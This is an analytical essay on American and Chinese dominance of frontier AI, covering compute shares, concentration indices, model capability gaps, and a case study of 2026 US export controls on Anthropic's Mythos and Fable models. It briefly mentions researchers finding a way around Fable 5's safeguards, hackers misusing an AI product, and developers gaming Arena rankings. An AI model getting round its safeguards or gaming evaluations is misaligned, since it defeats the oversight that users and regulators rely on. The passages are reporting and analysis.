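# American and Chinese dominance of frontier AI, and what it means for everyone else

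## What the two countries control, and how concentration is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models write and translate text, program computers, interpret images and documents, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies in the United States and China, known as frontier developers, train nearly all of them. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The best-known Chinese ones are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

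The United States and China also hold most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. People elsewhere, in Europe as much as in the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, usually excluding China), mostly use models built by foreign firms, often on machines that foreign firms own. Decisions made in Washington, San Francisco or Beijing may determine whether the software used by a ministry in Nairobi or a hospital in Lyon keeps working, how well it handles the local language and which safety rules apply to it. The degree of dependence varies considerably across the AI supply chain and with the method of measurement.

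### From chips to services

The chain begins with specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, while Google and Amazon design their own and Huawei supplies a small but growing share from China. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on a handful of suppliers for lithography machines, memory and packaging. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country.

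A developer uses these machines to train a model. It runs a huge body of text, code and images through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Developers have trained leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) over more than 100 days, though the biggest American developers no longer disclose how much training data they use, let alone what it contains. The finished model still needs chips every time somebody uses it. According to the consultancy BCG, a chatbot application passes a user's question to a model, which a cloud company hosts on chips in a data centre. The application, model, cloud and chips may each belong to a different company.

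The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats the chain as a production process and asks what a dominant supplier at one step can do to everyone further along. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a one percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. Gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone, makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price barely matters. But without gallium the manufacturer cannot make the chip at all. The same reasoning applies to models. A hospital might pay a few cents for each query its software sends to a foreign model and could manage if the price doubled, but losing access to the model would be harder to cope with.

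### Closed and open-weight models

Whether anyone can refuse access to a model depends on how its developer releases it. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can therefore cut off a customer or a whole country, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

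The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone with enough compute can download them, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of data, for instance in a local language. Nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and control over implementation among the reasons users choose such models. The organisation distinguishes open weights from open source, and the two differ widely in practice. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with open-source training code. A user of an open-weight model can usually alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

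The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 illustrates both kinds of access. Moonshot described the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, as the largest open-weight system in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, so people who wanted K3 as a service from the company had to wait. But Moonshot also planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model themselves, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, so a country without data centres would depend on whoever rents it the machines instead of on the developer.

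Roughly speaking, the leading American models in 2026 are closed and the leading Chinese ones are open, but there are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Meta's open-weight Llama models have served as the base for many national projects. Alibaba offers its large Qwen3-Max only through an API. For a foreign user, a model's country of origin determines which government could interfere, but whether interference would affect copies the user already has depends on how the model was released.

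### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal-sized suppliers scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

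Akimitsu applies the index to data on frontier models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. The sample includes 164 models released in 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. China's share is 48.2 percent and America's is 41.5 percent, and the squares of these shares, about 2,320 and 1,720, add up to roughly 4,040. The other 17 models would add only six to 107 points, depending on whether they came from 17 other countries or just one. An index of 4,040 corresponds to about two and a half countries with equal shares.

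Measured by developer, the same year's index is about 490, which corresponds to some twenty equal firms. The difference arises because the index squares each supplier's share. Two firms with 10 percent each contribute 100 + 100 = 200 points, while a single national supplier with their combined 20 percent contributes 400. Grouping the twenty-odd developers by country therefore turns a market that an antitrust lawyer would call fragmented into one far above the threshold.

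Which figure is more useful depends on the risk. A customer worried about prices has some protection from the twenty rivals, since an American firm that overcharges will lose business to other American firms. That competition doesn't protect a government worried about export controls (laws that require a licence to supply a good or service to foreigners), because one order from Washington can bind every American developer at once. The country index is the better guide to the risk of export controls, but it doesn't measure market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a national concentration figure may not match any market an antitrust authority would recognise.

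Akimitsu's figures show concentration by nationality rising steeply, from an index of roughly 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is less reliable because it covers only 23 models, released up to July. Two countries with half the models each would score 5,000, so a higher score means that one is ahead of the other. With 23 models, 5,539 is consistent with a split of 16, six and one. If three of the leader's 16 models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would be about 4,745. The rise from 2,977 in 2023 to a little over 4,040 in 2025 is much better evidence that concentration has increased, because it is based on well over a hundred models in each year.

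Even with a full year of data, which country comes first depends on how the sample is defined. Stanford HAI also uses Epoch AI's data, but it counts "notable" models, which Epoch's staff pick by hand for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. The United States leads that list for 2025 with 50 models to China's 30, whereas China leads in Akimitsu's sample. South Korea has five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The American and Chinese shares give an index of about 3,770, close to the one from Akimitsu's sample, so both lists show a similar concentration in the two countries.

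### Shares of compute

The figure in widest circulation is 90 percent. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opens with the statement that this share of the computing power for frontier AI lies in the United States and China. Its footnote leads to an estimate by Epoch AI from May 2025, which gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent. (GPUs are the graphics chips on which most AI runs.)

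A more recent estimate puts the two countries' combined share lower, at about 82 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, used customs records to trace where chips had gone. It found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. "About 90 percent" is now the high end of the range, but the two countries' share has not necessarily fallen, because the earlier estimate was based on known clusters and the newer one on trade flows.

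A data centre's owner decides whom it serves, though its location matters to the state where it stands. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) therefore attributes chips to companies, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

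The Chinese number is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI has separately estimated the smuggled chips at the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all China's compute, and adding it would lift the Chinese share of ownership from 5 percent to perhaps 7 or 8. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat their Chinese data as a lower bound, because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Even with these corrections, China's total remains far below the American one. BCG cites an analysis that puts American AI computing power at eight times China's. BCG's comparison of electrical capacity shows a smaller gap, with more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in the United States, 31 in China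 and 12 in the European Union, but it includes data centres that do no AI work.

Owning chips is also different from training frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta also use their chips to select advertisements and recommend posts. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The American share is therefore partly a reserve that its owners could redirect to frontier training or foreign customers.

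### How close the models are

The 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Stanford HAI based this on Arena, a public website that shows people two anonymous answers to the same request, asks them to vote for the better one, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a gap of 39 points or 2.7 percent.

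The percentage is not very informative, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any model's chance of winning a vote. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point lead is narrow: voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. But the scores reflect only what voters like, and Stanford HAI reports research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena standing by adapting to the platform.

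The gap is wider on harder tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and by this measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The two findings are compatible because, in a field that moves this quickly, a model can be half a year behind and still please most people in a short conversation.

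Comparing closed with open-weight models overlaps with comparing American with Chinese ones, but the two comparisons are not the same. In March 2026 the top open model on Arena was the Chinese GLM-5, with 1,454 points, but the strongest Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was closed and scored ten points higher. From January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

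In July, Kimi K3 changed some people's estimates of how far open models lag. Its developer, Moonshot, said it beat every model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, thought open models might now be two to three months behind, down from the usual estimate of six to nine, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). The same article reports an unnamed Anthropic executive claiming that week that the company led its Chinese competitors by six to 12 months. These people and companies have reasons to favour their own claims, but the lag also differs by task. Carey's *Mozilla Report* gives mid-2026 results on a demanding test of command-line work, in which GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open model scored 67.9 percent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months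 in October 2026, with China's GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. A government that wants a model to summarise letters can treat the two countries' products as equals, but a half-year lag would matter to one that wants to find flaws in its own banking software before an attacker does.

### What people use

Concentration looks different again when measured by usage. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one API. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the activity there and American developers about 33 percent. No provider had as much as a fifth of the activity, and the concentration index by provider was about 1,150, well under the antitrust threshold. Grouping the same shares by country gives an index of about 5,450.

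These figures come from one platform on one date, so the 66 percent does not measure China's share of world AI use. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models and compare prices, so one would expect them to pick cheap open models. The figures also leave out everyone who opens ChatGPT or Gemini on a phone, companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud, and the copies of open models that organisations run on their own machines.

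Chinese models' share of use is also much larger than their share of revenue. BCG gives a price of $1.71 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6, the top Chinese model in May 2026, against $11.25 for GPT-5.5. If every Chinese model on OpenRouter charged the Kimi price and every other model charged the GPT-5.5 price, Chinese models would handle two-thirds of the activity but collect about 23 percent of the revenue. This calculation is only illustrative, but figures for actual revenue show a similar gap. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, found that open models handle roughly a third of use and collect 4 percent of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue pays for the next generation of chips, so it can help sustain the American lead in compute, while the Chinese lead in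 downloads and requests has no comparable source of funding.

| What the source counts | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute since 2022, by destination of chips | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five firms) | just over 5% | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
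| Frontier models released | 2025 | 41% | 48% | Akimitsu |
| "Notable" models released | 2025 | 53% | 32% | Stanford HAI |
| Activity on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 33% | 66% | Akimitsu |

### Whether this is a duopoly

In economics, a duopoly is a market with two sellers, so the word is not literally accurate here, where the sellers are many companies. It also suggests two parties of similar weight, which is roughly true of model releases but not of compute. The American share of compute by location is about seven times the Chinese share, and a country looking for large amounts of computing power abroad must in practice look mainly to the United States.

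"Bipolar" fits somewhat better, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, prefers the term. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he describes the AI world as "currently bipolar" but puts heavy stress on the firms. He warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. On this view, small countries face danger from companies as well as from the two governments, and counting by nationality alone would miss a company that acts on its own.

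Mistral, a French company, scored 1,416 on Arena in March 2026. That was 87 points behind the leader, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 62 times out of 100, but only eight points behind DeepSeek and 81 ahead of Meta. A European buyer who needs a good general model can therefore get one from a European firm. South Korea has gone further than most. A consortium under SK Telecom used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips to train A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, from scratch, and published its weights for anyone to use commercially. CNAS concludes that Mistral and others offer alternatives at particular layers, but that none of them can replace the United States across the whole chain. "Duopoly" therefore overstates American and Chinese control of good general models, but is nearly accurate for the most advanced ones. For the chips that models run on, the term overstates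 China's position.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that AI may become multipolar, with more countries able to build competitive industries. It bases this on four trends of 2025 and early 2026. Military spending is going into AI with both civil and defence uses, and Ukraine, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the European Union all have growing firms in that market. American technology companies have drawn closer to their own government, which makes foreigners warier of buying from them. Governments are paying extra for suppliers they trust. Finally, investors may lose patience with the enormous sums going into frontier models, which could shift attention to cheaper open models.

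The paper calls its conclusions "inevitably speculative", and measurements so far contradict them, at least at the top. The five big American firms increased their share of compute through 2024 and 2025, and the country index for frontier models rose. But the argument doesn't really require anyone to catch up with OpenAI. Chatham House separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through an economy and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. Epoch AI provided some support for this in August 2025, when it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If year-old capability is good enough for most of what a country wants to do, a multipolar market could develop even while two countries still control the frontier.

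Segal sees the opposite possibility. If advanced models become useful enough in AI research to speed up their own improvement, the leaders would pull further ahead, and the middle powers (countries or blocs without a frontier developer but with some market or regulatory weight) would never catch up. Both forecasts start from the same distribution of chips and models, but they differ on how much a lag of months will matter, and for whom.

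## Claude Mythos and Fable: access granted abroad, then withdrawn

Finding security flaws in software is one task where a lead of a few months matters. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws and work out how to exploit them better than most human experts. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to sell to the public without stronger safeguards, so it offered it to organisations that maintain important software, to let them repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. First Anthropic and then the US government decided which foreigners could use the model, and those decisions changed several times between April and September.

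### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and began with about 50 partners. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists mostly large American partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. The British government's AI Security Institute was one early foreign tester, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

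Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. This is the company's own count for its own product. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the findings, telling the right people and writing the fixes. Late access to the model therefore delays the start of a long repair process.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. An unnamed source gave the Financial Times the names of fourteen of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain,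 Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one from the Global South. The list is incomplete, but the way Anthropic chose partners probably worked against small and poor countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and few organisations in Uganda or Bolivia operate on that scale.

Seven of the fourteen countries belong to the European Union, but EU institutions had no access. In the spring, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the European Commission a new model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the EU would ensure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

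The two sides met in San Francisco on 29 May, and Anthropic then invited ENISA to join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the invitation on 1 June. But an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Agence Europe that the parties still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". Heise reports that one open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. Until then, the US government had not barred anyone abroad from using the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency had waited two months because Anthropic chose who got access and negotiations with Brussels were slow.

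### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had extensive safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules under which the Commerce Department decides what American companies may send abroad. Commerce usually changes these rules in public, but it can also privately notify a single company that a certain transaction now requires a licence, with immediate effect. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

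This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement covered a bank in Frankfurt, a French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco and Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

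Under the order, Americans could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, lists the practical obstacles: the registration form doesn't ask for citizenship, cheap software can disguise a user's location, and an American can forward an answer to a foreigner. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone by midnight. Its older models stayed available.

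The Commerce Department gave no specific reason in its letter, but the government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Some early partners kept the older Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, identifies two, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American. Constantin also says the order cut off ENISA, though the agency had no working access at the time. The foreign institutions that had joined on 2 June were in the programme for ten days.

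### How access came back

Anthropic and the administration negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study by two University of Surrey academics (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado) reports that roughly 100 vetted institutions, all in the United States, regained Mythos 5 under this arrangement.

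Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. These dates come from Anthropic's notice of 30 June, which announced that Fable 5 would return the next day, and an update confirming that it did. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) instead gives 30 June as the date the public regained access.

That applied to users everywhere, but Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said only that it was still working with the government to extend access to them. A French power company that wanted to search its control software with Mythos 5 had no date to plan for, even though people in France could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

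ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency began testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear how much of the delay Washington caused. The formal controls account for only 18 days of it, but the talks between Anthropic and ENISA began before the order and continued for months afterwards, and Anthropic was clearing new Mythos 5 partners with the government for at least part of that time.

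OpenAI's customers faced a similar restriction. In late June the government asked the company to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It is unclear how much choice OpenAI had. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, writes at one point that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company and at another that it barred a public release. Until the government dropped this restriction too, it shut out all unvetted customers, including Americans.

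A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to OpenAI, but by the end of the month it could not get OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6, either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

### The rule that Washington had abandoned

The United States had briefly adopted a more orderly system. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to American technology, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power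 they could import. Several allies in the middle group complained.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", and did not replace it. Thirteen months later it imposed a control that was in some ways much broader. The Diffusion Rule set out in advance how each country would be treated, while the June order treated Japan and Russia alike. For models, the earlier rule restricted only weights, which a foreign hospital or ministry does not receive when it uses a closed model through an API.

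### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department has the authority to license exports, so the legality of the June order depends on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when it answers a foreigner's prompt. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible exports: the weights, the content of the answers and access to the running model.

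The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A control on the weights could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers who work with them directly, but it would not apply to customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might lock out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

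The argument that the models' answers are exports is more inventive. The regulations count any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If a model explained to a foreigner how to build one, the explanation could be an export. This would cover a small fraction of what Fable 5 produces. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones such as translations and spreadsheets, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the further difficulty that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

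The remaining question is whether giving someone access to a model is a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that chatting with a model probably isn't one. A user types a question and gets text back without seeing the weights, architecture or code. When Commerce revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "potential access" to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The definition of deemed exports also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct some of the source code from it.

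Commerce could reply that access leaks technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, a slow and laborious process whose possibility doesn't make the sale of a program a release of its source code. That comparison may be too favourable to Anthropic, since the company has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities in this way. But distillation takes systematic, large-scale querying, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for cutting off individual users, such as an accountant in Madrid.

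The House of Representatives has also acted as if existing law does not cover access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill only to clarify what the law already covers.

The provisions Commerce cited fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreigners and named no military use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used private letters before but calls the breadth of this one "unprecedented", because such letters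 normally concern particular customers.

Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, when only the government and Anthropic had seen the letter, and had to guess which legal theory Commerce was using. Bloomberg published the text the next day, and its wording suggested a theory based on the models themselves, which has the weakest support.

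Other powers might have served the government better, though each has a gap. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which excludes "informational materials". That exclusion might well cover a model's answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made this argument when it sued on 23 June. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used that doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

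Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. A court ruling could still make another such order harder to issue, but it would be little help to a foreign customer in the meantime, because an "is informed" letter takes effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months or years.

### The security case

The government had reasons for alarm. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep ordinary subscribers from using those abilities. State-backed hackers had already used one of Anthropic's products in an espionage campaign in 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, American officials also suspected that organisations in China could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States. An official with a credible report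 of a hole in the safeguards might reasonably cut off access, which could be restored later, rather than risk an irreversible attack.

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave the administration's version of events. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He called the order a reluctant last resort and said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said, in remarks reproduced by InfoQ (2026), that the administration hoped to see the problem fixed and Fable back on sale "as soon as possible".

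Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do everything in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, said they involved "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI" and called the order an "own goal". The government published no evidence to the contrary. If Anthropic is right, the order took a tool away from defenders without depriving attackers of any capability, since they could download Kimi.

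Even if the hole was as serious as Sacks believed, restricting access by nationality was an odd way to deal with it. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off the German and Japanese companies that Anthropic had just recruited to repair their systems. It also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from working on the fix. A second worry may have been behind the order. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a newsletter's summary of a TechCrunch article, mentions reported concern about a South Korean telecom company's access to Mythos. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but such a concern would explain why the order singled out foreigners.

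Some observers suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) suggested that the target may have been the company more than foreigners' use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The restriction on GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against this theory, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute. Foreign customers could reduce their risk by buying from several American developers if the administration was punishing one company, but they would need a supplier outside the United States if it was acting on a general worry about cyber capabilities.

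### Reactions abroad

The order came days before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, accepted part of the American argument, calling the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI. But he called the limits themselves a "bad thing" and the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported. He did not ask Washington to give up controls altogether. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with the other leaders and technology executives on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

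Politicians from the centre to the far right responded by calling for sovereign AI, meaning more national or European control over the technology. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among them. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". In Britain, lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when access was withdrawn.

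The French AI and Digital Council saw the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about for months, but thought it unlikely that ordinary digital services, such as office software and cloud hosting, would be cut off on a large scale or for long. It did find an earlier cut-off in October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, after an executive order from President Trump.

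Washington had recently tried to protect itself from the same danger. On 5 June the administration issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the government compelled Anthropic to do that to America's allies. The essay also reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found it baffling that Washington would loosen controls on advanced chips for China and then block friendly governments from a model they were using to find weaknesses in their own systems.

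Many American critics worried most that customers would leave. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, describing the industry as "frozen in place". Saif Khan, who used to advise the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, makes a similar argument. These forecasts mostly date from the first weeks after the order, and none included figures on customers who had switched. China could also restrict its developers' future releases, so customers who move to Chinese models and want later versions would still depend on a foreign government.

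### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in 2019 in their theory of weaponized interdependence. Global networks such as banking and the internet tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it as a chokepoint to cut others off, or watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them. In their view, the June order closed a chokepoint.

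The panopticon effect has had less attention, but there are signs of it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards. In June it promised to notify the US government when it finds significant misuse and to give officials its threat reports before publication. Anthropic therefore holds a record of what a foreign ministry types into Fable for a month, under American jurisdiction, although none of these measures lets Washington see it.

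The case fits Farrell and Newman's theory poorly in one respect. They are mainly concerned with coercion, where a state uses a hub to extract something from others. As far as anyone has reported, Washington asked nothing of France or Japan in June. Its dispute was with Anthropic, and the allies lost access as a side effect. That may be little comfort to them, because a coerced government can at least negotiate over the demand.

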